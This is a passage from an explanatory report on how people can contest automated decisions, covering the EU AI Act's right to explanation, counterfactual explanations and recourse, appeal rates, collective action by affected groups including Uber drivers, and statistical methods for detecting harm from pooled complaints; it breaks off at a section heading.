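It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, but it did not amend Article 86. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. On paper, the right to an explanation therefore began in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that in practice the right follows the later date, which seems the safer assumption for an applicant in December 2026.

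Even after that date, many older systems may be exempt, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Under a literal reading, a private employer that started using a tool in 2026 and never significantly changed it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

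### What a counterfactual explanation shows

The kind of explanation the court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case is called a counterfactual explanation. It tells a person how her data would have had to differ for the model to reach another decision. Software usually finds one by searching for a small change to her data that reverses the result.

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with income and debts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 36:

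score = income + 2 × years in present job − debts

An applicant with an income of €32,000, three years in her job and debts of €8,000 scores 32 + 6 − 8 = 30. She would have succeeded with an income of €38,000, with debts of €2,000, or with six years in the job. All three statements are true, and the lender can choose which one to send her.

Telling a rejected loan applicant "you would have been accepted with an income of €38,000" gives her useful advice. If she gets a raise of €6,000 and the lender keeps the same formula, her next application will succeed. Getting a different decision this way is called recourse, and it treats the original refusal as correct.

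The same statement doesn't tell her whether the refusal was right. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. If 60% of people with her income, job history and debts repay, the refusal followed the lender's policy. If 95% repay, the formula gave the wrong result. The counterfactual is the same in both cases because it depends only on the formula, not on who repays.

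A counterfactual may still expose a mistake by luck. If her debts are really €2,000 and the lender's file is out of date, the statement about debts will alert her to the error, but the statement about income might send her looking for a raise she doesn't need. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar mortgage application and recommend the simpler step of showing applicants the recorded data and asking whether it is correct.

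That would not help the job applicant, whose data are correct. The tool rejects far fewer qualified people with other feature combinations, so changing almost any one of her twelve features would probably have got her through. She might learn from an explanation that she would have been accepted with two previous employers instead of one. This sounds like an ordinary job requirement and gives her no reason to suspect that the tool fails most people with her combination.

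### What would show that the decision was wrong

Contestation starts from the opposite assumption to recourse, that the decision may be mistaken and someone should review and reverse it. To define a mistake precisely, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, compare three decisions about the same person:

- With perfect knowledge, a lender would accept her if *y* = 1, meaning that she would in fact repay.
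- Knowing only her true features *x*, the lender should accept her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the real probability that someone with those features repays and *τ* is the lender's chosen threshold.
- In practice, the lender accepts her if *m*(*r*) > *τ*, where *m* is its model and *r* is what its records contain about her.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the one the decision-maker would have made with perfect knowledge, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the one the person's true features justify. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and refuses an applicant whose chance it correctly estimates at 70%. If she would in fact have repaid, the refusal is normatively contestable, but it is not epistemically contestable, because the lender judged the available facts correctly. Both tests use the lender's own goals, so she does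 not have to persuade it to adopt a more generous policy.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation is not enough to establish either kind of mistake. An applicant might learn that a trivial change in her data would have reversed the decision, and object that people so similar should get the same result. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of the two cases, but that may be the other one, which it should also have rejected. A small difference can also matter, as when a lender accepts an applicant aged 18 and refuses one aged 17. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar conclusions about two other popular explanation methods. Most models make errors somewhere near any given person, so she can infer little about her own case from evidence of one.

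They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is incorrect data. If correcting her record changes the model's decision, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To find out whether the decision changes, she would need permission to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, which they call what-if access.

Disagreement among equally good models is another. Her true features can justify only one decision, so the models that decide the other way must be wrong. Whichever side is right, the share of wrong models is at least as large as the minority's share. Assuming her data are correct, the chance that a randomly chosen competing model would misjudge her is therefore at least the conflict ratio described earlier.

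This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it concerns the process of picking a model more than the decision she received. In the earlier example with five models, applicant C can infer from her ratio of 0.2 that at least one of the five models is wrong about her, but not whether the employer's model is. Applicant A, whom every model failed, would have no evidence.

The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than the best possible decisions based on less. But nobody has a model that calculates how much drafts should change the probability of cheating, so the student has to persuade a person. The job applicant's most promising evidence is probably a work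 sample or a former manager's reference, which could win her an interview without revealing that the tool had also failed 39 other people.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence. They read the right to express a point of view as covering additional facts, and the right to an explanation as covering what-if queries and disagreement among models. The argument is strongest for additional facts. The regulation doesn't mention what-if queries or disagreement among models, so a court would have to read them into it.

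### A lower standard for starting a review

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they adopt the second, lower standard. Under their definition, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error.

A counterfactual can meet that standard, most clearly when it changes a feature that the decision-maker should not have used. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected applicant called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he should be able to demand a review on the ground of race even if a computer rates the extra year as the smaller change. Recourse requires features that people can change, such as experience, while contestation often depends on features they can't change, such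 as race. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes, and an employer that chooses which explanation to send has a reason to avoid the incriminating one.

Sending people every explanation is unrealistic. A model might reject someone it would have accepted as a white man, yet still reject them if only their race or only their sex were different, so each combination of features needs its own check. With twelve yes/no features, there are 4,095 alternatives to a person's actual data. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions of their choice, with help from case workers who know the system and the relevant law. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

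The two papers disagree less than their definitions suggest. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that signs of a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge, while Huang and Grote accept that a counterfactual alone is often insufficient or unhelpful. They differ mainly on how much a person should have to show before someone reviews the decision. The lower standard seems right for a first request, since the organisation has nearly all the information. But it helps only if the reviewer examines the case independently, because a reviewer who only checks that the score was below the threshold will confirm the mistake.

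Among Huang and Grote's cases, Yaojun's is the closest to that of someone with a rare feature combination and no discrimination claim. He is a vegan, and a hospital's model places him at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from the counterfactual that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and iron deficiency doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him see which assumption to challenge, but his evidence against the prediction is his diagnosis, which in the other paper's terms is a fact the model never considered. He also needs enough medical knowledge to see the connection, and a rejected job applicant may not have comparable knowledge of what predicts success at work.

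*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate in credit scoring, and that "explanation" should have a broad legal meaning.

### Recourse when the model may change

An applicant who can't contest the decision may try to follow the advice instead, but it may stop working when the lender changes its model.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measures how much harder it is to find advice that works for every competing model. One experiment used German credit data and 24 simple models to study people rejected by at least half of them. It set a budget for how far each person could change. A budget of 2 allowed a change of two standard deviations in one feature, or smaller changes in several.

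| What the advice had to achieve within a budget of 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Satisfy one given model, on average | 92.5% |
| Satisfy every model, with different advice for each | 64.4% |
| Satisfy every model with the same advice | 57.2% |

Most of the fall comes from people who had at least one model they could not satisfy, whatever they did. More money or effort could largely solve the problem, since Jabbari's method found common advice for 99.7% of people with a budget of 5, but this doesn't help people who can't make the larger change. Advice that satisfied the known models was also less reliable with new ones. In a related test with the smaller budget, the method's advice satisfied all 24 known models for 57% of people, but all 50 models in a further set for only 35.5%.

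Advice that still works after the model changes has another drawback, which *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) examines in theory and on 39 datasets. Competing models tend to agree about people who resemble many past successes, so the safest advice steers everyone towards the majority's circumstances. That advice is harder for underrepresented groups to follow and leaves people fewer ways to succeed.

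Ganesh and colleagues object to putting the whole burden on applicants. A lender that replaces its model usually has several equally good candidates, so it could choose one that approves applicants who followed its earlier advice. This would make recourse fairer, but it wouldn't correct the original decision. A qualified applicant rejected by a faulty tool could still spend a year meeting requirements that should never have applied.

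### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to cover older and disabled Americans. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures include denials by staff as well as any that involved an algorithm.

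Appeals are even rarer for claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reviewed. One likely reason patients appeal prior authorization denials more often is that a doctor who is waiting to treat them has a strong reason to help. A patient who has already received care may have to pay or dispute the bill alone.

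People appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. That success rate doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case, a lot at stake, or a doctor's office that knows the procedure. Successful appeals account for about 9% of all denials (11.5% × 80.7%). Nobody appealed 88.5% of denials, so the share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal could in principle be anywhere from 9% to nearly 98%.

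A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was careless. A doctor may send records on appeal that the insurer had not seen. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the denial may have been justified by the facts on file but still wrong about the patient. An insurer may also reverse a denial because a dispute would cost more than the treatment.

A study of credit reports shows how to avoid the selection problem. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission recruited 1,001 randomly selected consumers, and researchers helped them check their files. About 26% found and disputed a potentially important error, and nearly four-fifths of those people, or about 21% of the whole sample, got at least one report changed. The researchers could not have calculated the 21% figure if they had studied only people who complained on their own initiative.

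The same method would work for other automated decisions. An operator could have qualified staff review a random sample of rejections, whether or not anyone appealed. This would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it might miss a small group. A random sample of 1,000 of the hiring tool's 10,035 wrongful rejections would include about four of the 40 people with the troublesome combination.

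### When an appeal corrects the system

A successful appeal usually changes one decision. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people should be able to get an impartial second look, with published timelines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". The hiring example shows why both matter. At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate, about five of its 40 victims would appeal. The employer could interview all five without changing the tool. The other 35 would still have lost their chance, and the tool would keep rejecting most qualified people with the same combination.

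To learn from those five appeals, the employer would need to keep each applicant's recorded features, the model version, the score and the threshold. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years. A reviewer needs these records to tell whether the tool or the data was at fault, though keeping them doesn't by itself correct anything.

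The reviewer would also have to record why she reversed the decision, not only that she granted the appeal, since different causes call for different repairs. If a supplier sent the wrong data, the employer should check everyone whose data came from that supplier. If the applicant produced a relevant fact that the tool never collected, the employer might add a question to its form. If the tool produced the wrong result from accurate and sufficient data, someone should examine how it treats people with similar data.

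Five appeals could easily go unnoticed. If people appealed all wrongful rejections at the same rate, the employer would receive about 1,150 appeals, and these five would make up less than 0.5% of them. To find the pattern, someone would have to group the appeals by feature combination and compare each total with the number of applicants who had that combination. Determining the minimum number of pooled complaints needed to establish a pattern is a statistical problem.

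Once the employer finds a fault, it should search its past decisions and reopen similar cases, including those of people who never appealed. It should also test any new version of the tool before using it, in case the errors now affect other people instead. Retraining the tool only on successful appeals may improve it mainly for the kinds of people who appeal.

An operator may have little reason to do all this. An insurer that reverses every mistaken denial on appeal still saves money on the ones nobody challenges, and it would lose that saving if it repaired the system. In hiring, the work is also split between companies. The employer hears from the applicant, but often only the vendor can change the model or see how it performs for other employers. Unless their contract requires the employer to report reversals and the vendor to investigate them, the vendor may never learn of an appeal.

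## Why affected people rarely act together

An applicant whom the hiring tool rejected because of her combination of features would have a stronger case if she joined the 39 others. Their rejections form a pattern that no single appeal can show, and they could split the cost of an expert to examine the tool. But people in this position rarely organize. Most don't know that they have anything in common, and even for those who find one another, a joint challenge may cost more than they could recover.

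### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily work together to advance it. His argument concerns benefits that nobody can withhold from those who didn't help to obtain them. If a few rejected applicants force an employer to repair its hiring tool, every later applicant benefits, including those who contributed nothing. Each person does best by leaving the effort and expense to others, which economists call free riding. If enough people reason this way, nobody acts, even though everyone would have gained.

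The problem tends to get worse as a group grows. In a small group, members notice who isn't contributing, and one of them may gain enough from the result to do everything needed to get it. In a large group, a single contribution makes almost no difference to the result. Olson concluded that large groups stay unorganized unless contributors get a separate reward or someone compels members to contribute. A union, for example, may offer its members legal advice that other workers can't get.

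The argument is weaker for compensation than for repairs, because a settlement can pay only the people who joined the claim. It is stronger for evidence, because once some applicants have paid for an expert's analysis and made it public, others can use it for free.

### When the evidence costs more than the harm

Suppose each wrongly rejected applicant lost $2,000 and an expert analysis of the tool costs $150,000. The group would need 75 members for their combined losses to equal the cost of the analysis, so whether it is worth paying for depends heavily on who counts as a member.

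| Group | People | Total loss | Cost of the analysis per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected, with the rare combination | 40 | $80,000 | $3,750 |
| Everyone wrongly rejected | 10,035 | $20,070,000 | $14.95 |

Even if all 40 join and are certain to win, each would pay $3,750 for the analysis to recover $2,000. The amount at stake is even lower, because about five of them would have lost their chance to ordinary errors anyway. With losses of $2,000 each, a group needs at least 75 members to cover the cost of the analysis.

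The small group can't afford the analysis. All 10,035 people could easily afford it at about $15 each, but Olson's problem would make the money hard to collect. If everyone benefits whether or not they pay, a $15 payment is worth making only if it raises the chance of winning $2,000 by at least 0.75 percentage points, and one payment among 10,035 almost certainly doesn't.

Widening the group also changes what its members have to prove. Evidence that the tool mishandles one combination does not help the other 9,995 people, whom it rejected through ordinary errors. The whole group would need a shared complaint, such as the employer's failure to give a legally required notice. In the United States, class certification rules determine whether a court will let such a broad group sue together.

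More people can also have the same complaint if several employers use the same tool. If three employers used it on similar pools of applicants, about 120 people would share the grievance, with $240,000 at stake in total. Algorithmic monoculture of this kind exposes more people to a fault, but the larger total may also make the fault worth investigating.

### Recognizing an injury

Olson's theory starts with people who know what they stand to gain, but many of those harmed by an automated decision don't know this. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from an injury to a legal dispute into three steps. In "naming", a person recognizes that an experience has injured her. In "blaming", she holds someone else responsible. In "claiming", she asks that person or organization for a remedy. People can drop out at every step, so the number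 of disputes that reach a court is a poor guide to how many injuries occurred.

People can name a harm more easily when they share a visible trait. If an employer rejects every woman in a department who applies for promotion and accepts most of the men, the women can compare results, and they already know the term "sex discrimination" for what they suspect. Two people who share the rare combination of traits that the hiring tool rejects could sit at neighboring desks without noticing what they have in common. Each knows only that she didn't get an interview, which is an ordinary part of looking for work.

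People who do suspect a fault may not know whether to blame the employer or the vendor, or what to ask for. If half the people at each step went on to the next, the 40 would shrink to 20, then 10, then 5. At that rate, it would take 600 victims to produce the 75 claimants who could pay for the analysis.

### Who challenges AI systems

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made concrete demands of an organization over its use of AI. The cases came from an incident database, earlier research and news reports. The paper identifies four kinds of challengers: affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and regulators.

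Affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 cases, and public-interest groups took part in 31. Affected individuals acted without any of the other three kinds of participant in only two cases. In one, a customer won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. He could see the chatbot's answer and the fare he had overpaid, so he had little trouble identifying the injury and whom to blame. In the other, a McDonald's customer sued over the collection of biometric data at a drive-through and achieved little or nothing.

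The study relied on publicly visible disputes, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how often individuals complain alone and get nowhere. It also can't include people who never recognized an injury. Its figures show that the challenges the public hears about usually have an organization behind them.

The case of England's 2020 A-levels suggests that people can organize quickly without sharing a protected characteristic. That August, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of grades in the exams, which decide many university places. It hit state schools hardest, but the affected students also got their results on the same day, knew others in the same position, and could compare their grades with their teachers' assessments. After protests and threats of legal action, the government restored the teachers' grades within days. Rejected job applicants rarely get their results on the same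 day, know others who were rejected, or have an independent assessment to compare with their score.

### How organizations resist

Pi and colleagues found that organizations tend to push back in six ways, often using several in the same dispute.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, argued that only its clients made hiring decisions |
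| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to people who had gained hours of home care, although nearly half had suffered large cuts |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that recipients had to exhaust its internal appeals before going to court |
| Defending the algorithm | The British prime minister called the A-level grades "robust" and "dependable" |
| Withholding information | Idaho called the formula it used to set care budgets a trade secret |
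| Conceding a little, or slowly | Arkansas adjusted individual plaintiffs' care while resisting an audit of the system |

Courts rejected Workday's defense that it bore no responsibility and Arkansas's defense about internal appeals. But answering even a failed defense takes time and money, so $150,000 for an expert might be only part of what the hiring tool's victims would have to spend.

Small concessions are especially effective against scattered people. If an employer offers interviews to the few applicants who complain, it settles with the only people likely to investigate its hiring tool. Companies can also deny harm more easily when each challenger can document only her own case. Pi and colleagues advise people to collect reports of harm early and to identify every company involved in building and using the system.

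### What lowers the cost

When a lawyer works for a share of the recovery, victims don't have to pay in advance. This deals with part of the free-rider problem, because the fee comes out of the winnings. It doesn't help a group whose total losses are too small for the lawyer's share to cover the costs. If the lawyer takes a third, the 40 people's claims would bring the lawyer at most about $26,700, far less than the $150,000 cost of the expert. The 10,035 people's claims could bring the lawyer nearly $6.7 million, so even a 3% chance of winning would justify paying for the expert, though not necessarily the lawyer's own time.

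Unions and advocacy bodies can spread costs over many disputes. They already have staff, members and some money, and they can reuse what they learn. The first analysis of a vendor's tool might cost $150,000, but an organization that kept the software and the expertise could probably do the next one for less. Because a win would help its other members, it may also take on a case too small to pay for itself.

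Victims can gather evidence more cheaply by pooling their data. If each victim obtains her own records and shares them, the group can look for a pattern without first persuading a court to order the company to open its files. Public complaint databases can serve a similar purpose, as long as people know they have something to report.

### What Uber drivers learned from pooled data

Uber drivers in Britain have used their rights of access in this way. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The organization requested drivers' data on their behalf, and 258 drivers contributed records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response from Uber typically contained 40 to 45 files. The fare and payment records had no common trip number, so the researchers matched them by time.

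The drivers wanted to know how their work had changed since early 2023, when Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing" in Britain. Uber had previously calculated fares from time and distance and kept a fixed 25%. Under the new system, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. The app no longer showed drivers what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking, but the data they obtained through access requests still included the fares.

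Uber's average share had stayed at 25%, as the company said, but its median share had risen to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half the fare. It tended to take a larger share of more expensive fares. Drivers' average hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after.

Averages over all drivers can mislead because drivers join and leave, so Binns and colleagues followed the 114 drivers who had data for every month of both years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two sets had earned similar amounts beforehand, and the researchers found no clear difference between them in hours worked or years of experience. The sets differed slightly in how many jobs they accepted and how Uber divided their fares, which might explain part of the gap. A driver who had lost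 money could not have used these traits to identify others who had.

The drivers studied had signed up with Worker Info Exchange, and may have had more problems than most of Britain's 100,000 or so Uber drivers. The study also couldn't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as changes in the number of drivers competing for jobs. It is much stronger evidence that these drivers' pay fell than that dynamic pricing caused the fall.

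Workers for Shipt, an American delivery service, pooled their pay information through a tool called the Shipt Calculator. Binns and colleagues note that the project found that a new pay algorithm affected workers inconsistently.

Uber drivers' clearest court wins over the company's algorithms so far concern access to data and automated dismissals. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had violated drivers' data protection rights and could not use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. That October, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

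A larger claim, over pay, is now before Amsterdam's district court. It concerns about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK and alleges that Uber unlawfully uses automated profiling to set pay and allocate work (Irish Examiner, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). Uber rejects the allegations and says it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behavior.

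The claim combines several ways of lowering the cost. Worker Info Exchange is leading it, and an investment firm, Innsworth Capital, has agreed to finance it, according to Litigation Finance Insider. The European Trade Union Confederation described its cooperation with the organizers in *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025).

Drivers have advantages that rejected job applicants lack. They work for the same company, see their pay every week, and could join an organization that already existed. Their losses may also recur every year. Average hourly pay for the 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07, a loss of about £2,090 a year for someone who works 30 hours a week for 48 weeks. That is more than the $2,000 loss assumed for each applicant in the hiring example.

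### Changing a model by changing its data

Users can also coordinate to change the data a company learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) began the formal study of this approach. In its basic strategy, members of a group agree on a signal, such as an unusual formatting character in a résumé, and attach it to the outcome they want the model to predict. A model trained on their data learns to connect the two, so anyone who later adds the signal is more likely to get that outcome.

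If the company trains the best possible model on the altered data, the strategy's success rate has a guaranteed minimum:

success ≥ 1 − *Δ* × *ξ* × (1 − *α*) ÷ *α*

Here *α* is the fraction of people in the collective, and *ξ* is an upper limit on how often the signal occurs in ordinary data. *Δ*, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly ordinary data containing the signal favor some other outcome. If the signal appears in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés and *Δ* is 1, the worst case, a collective of 0.1% of users would succeed at least 90% of the time. A small group can have a large effect because the model has few other examples of the signal to learn from.

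Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using 25,000 of them to train a model that predicts people's skills. When the collective could change both the résumés and the skills recorded for them, it needed to change fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already listed the desired skill, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, it could get the model to predict that skill but not to rank it first consistently.

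Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, applied the approach to discrimination. Members of a disadvantaged minority estimate which of them would have had a favorable outcome if they had belonged to the majority, then change those members' recorded outcomes in the training data. In experiments, this substantially reduced the gap in error rates between the groups while slightly reducing accuracy. The improvement leveled off once the collective's fraction reached about 0.3. The method requires people to know that they belong to the minority and what its members have in common.

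Other extensions examine what happens when several collectives act on the same model. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group also acted. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derived minimum success rates that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. These rates depend on the groups' sizes and how far their goals conflict. The researchers also cite evidence that differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, can impede collective action.

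These methods suit people who already know one another, such as drivers in a union or freelancers on a shared forum. Members have to agree on a signal, use it consistently, and keep contributing data that the company trains on. The 50 people with the rare combination would be 0.05% of applicants, which might be enough in theory. But they can't agree on a signal until they find one another, and twelve yes/no answers leave no room for a harmless one. They also may not control the training data. Pymetrics, for example, drew its examples of success from clients' current employees, so a rejected applicant could not have supplied any.

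Free riding remains a problem. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's argument by supposing that joining costs *c* and that people who stay out still get a fraction *γ* of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the benefit to each member is greater than *c* ÷ (1 − *γ*). If joining takes $100 worth of effort and outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the collective must deliver more than $1,000 to each member for joining to be worthwhile. A collective large enough to pass this threshold can keep attracting members on its own, but someone may have to pay the first members to join.

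## Finding a pattern by pooling individual reports

If the 40 applicants whom the hiring tool failed each reported her rejection to the same place, they would not have to find one another. Whoever collected the reports could notice that one combination of features kept turning up. The hard part is telling a real pattern from coincidence, because most reports will concern ordinary errors and nobody knows in advance which of thousands of combinations to watch.

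Dai and colleagues designed a statistical method for finding patterns in pooled reports. Each report must state the person's features, and the administrator (the person or body collecting the reports) must know how common each group is among everyone the system has assessed.

### Comparing two shares

If people over 60 are 10% of a lender's applicants and send 10% of the reports, the reports give no reason to think the lender treats them unusually. If they send 30%, they are over-represented by a factor of three. The administrator chooses a factor *β* in advance and looks for strong evidence that, for some group:

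share of reports > *β* × share of all people assessed

A group can be any set of people that the recorded features define, and groups can overlap. The administrator could test women, people over 60 and women over 60 at the same time, or every combination of twelve features. No group has to correspond to a protected characteristic.

Using shares avoids the problem that most people never report. If only one in twenty harmed people in every group comes forward, each group's share of the reports is the same as if everyone had.

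### From over-reporting to harm

Groups may differ in how readily they report, so a group can be over-represented without suffering more harm. Dai and colleagues separate the two causes with Bayes' rule, which gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to report

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. If a group sends at least *β* times its expected share of reports, and at most *b* times as many reports per harmed person as the overall average, its relative risk is at least *β* ÷ *b*.

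In the paper's example, a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm. They therefore suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If the group is 10% of the population, it would be expected to send 100 of every 1,000 reports, but it sends 175. Greater readiness to report can explain at most 35 of those, and the remaining 140 are still 40% more than expected.

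The administrator can't calculate *b* from the reports alone, so she has to assume a value or investigate. She has more room for error when the disparity is severe. The 50 people in the hiring example are 0.05% of applicants but about 0.4% of those wrongly rejected, so their share of reports would be about eight times their share of applicants if everyone wrongly rejected were equally likely to report. Even if she assumed that the group was twice as likely as average to report, she could still conclude from that ratio that its risk of wrongful rejection was four times the average.

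### When to raise the alarm

An ordinary significance test is designed to be run once. If an administrator repeats it after every report, it will eventually flag some group by chance, even when there is no real pattern of harm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to a chosen error level *α*, such as 10%, however many reports arrive.

Testing more groups also makes at least one false alarm more likely. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the overall error level by the number of groups. With 29 groups and an overall level of 10%, each group's test can have at most a 0.34% chance of a false alarm.

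The simpler of their two methods, a sequential Z-test, counts the reports from each group. After *t* reports, it raises the alarm if the count exceeds:

*t* × *β* × *p* + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*N* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*))

Here *p* is the group's share of all people assessed and *N* is the number of groups. The first term is the expected count if the group is over-represented by exactly *β*, and the second is a safety margin. In the cautious version *C* is ½, which keeps false alarms within the error level from the first report onward. A faster version sets *C* to √(*βp*(1 − *βp*)), which gives small groups a much narrower margin. This version keeps to the error level only approximately and can miss it badly early on, so the administrator must require a minimum number of reports before any alarm.

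Suppose a group is 10% of the population, the factor is 1.5, and the administrator is testing 29 groups at the 10% level. After 1,000 reports, the first term is 150 and the cautious margin is 74, so the alarm sounds if more than 224 reports come from the group. If she were testing only this group, the limit would be 211.

The second method treats the test as a gambling game. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Each report multiplies her money as follows:

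- by 1 + *λ* × (1 − *βp*) if it comes from the group
- by 1 − *λ* × *βp* if it does not

The size of the bet, *λ*, runs from 0 to 1, and the procedure adjusts it based on earlier reports. If the group's share of reports is no more than *β* times its share of people, the game is at best fair, so she can't expect to make money. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups and a 10% error level, she raises the alarm when her money for any group reaches 29 ÷ 0.1 = $290.

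### The vaccine test

Dai and colleagues first tried the methods on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Patients may report to it, but vaccine manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. The researchers defined 29 groups by age and sex, used government statistics to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people, and replayed the 2021 reports in the order they arrived.

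With a factor of 2 and a 10% error level, every method identified men aged 18 to 29 first. The faster Z-test needed 34 reports, the betting test 61 and the cautious Z-test 69, so the alarm would have come between 22 February and 28 March. The methods identified boys aged 12 to 17 next, after 241 to 530 reports. Regulators did not authorize a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. Even with a factor of 3, the methods identified the young men after 70 to 111 reports.

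Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk, so the methods found the right group and might have found it sooner. But the researchers already knew what to look for. They kept only reports that mentioned myocarditis, which doctors' case studies had drawn attention to in early 2021, and they divided people by age and sex, which turned out to be the relevant traits. The harm was also unusually easy to report, since patients had a diagnosis and knew when they had been vaccinated.

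### The mortgage test

The second experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in these data even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took applications to three of the largest lenders and counted a denial as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, after dropping any group that made up less than 0.1% of applicants.

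No one had collected reports about these decisions, so the researchers simulated reports under three assumptions about who would complain. The table gives the number of reports the betting test needed before its first alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings.

| Who reports | Factor 1.2 | Factor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 9,977 |
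| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

The groups that the betting test identified first did suffer more harm, with an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98 in these six settings. Reports from people with poor finances, most of whom the experiment did not count as harmed, triggered the alarm sooner but tended to point to less severely harmed groups.

The faster Z-test needed 60 to 85 reports at a factor of 1.2, but it was less reliable. In one setting with a factor of 1.6 and mostly misleading reports, the groups it identified first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The cautious Z-test was much slower than the betting test and in one setting never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend the betting test as the best compromise, starting with a low factor and raising it over time.

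The simulated applicants reported far more often than real ones probably would. Under the first assumption, 90% of the denied applicants with healthy finances complained, whereas patients appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. A lower reporting rate doesn't necessarily change how many reports the test needs, but the reports take longer to accumulate.

### How many reports the 50 applicants would need

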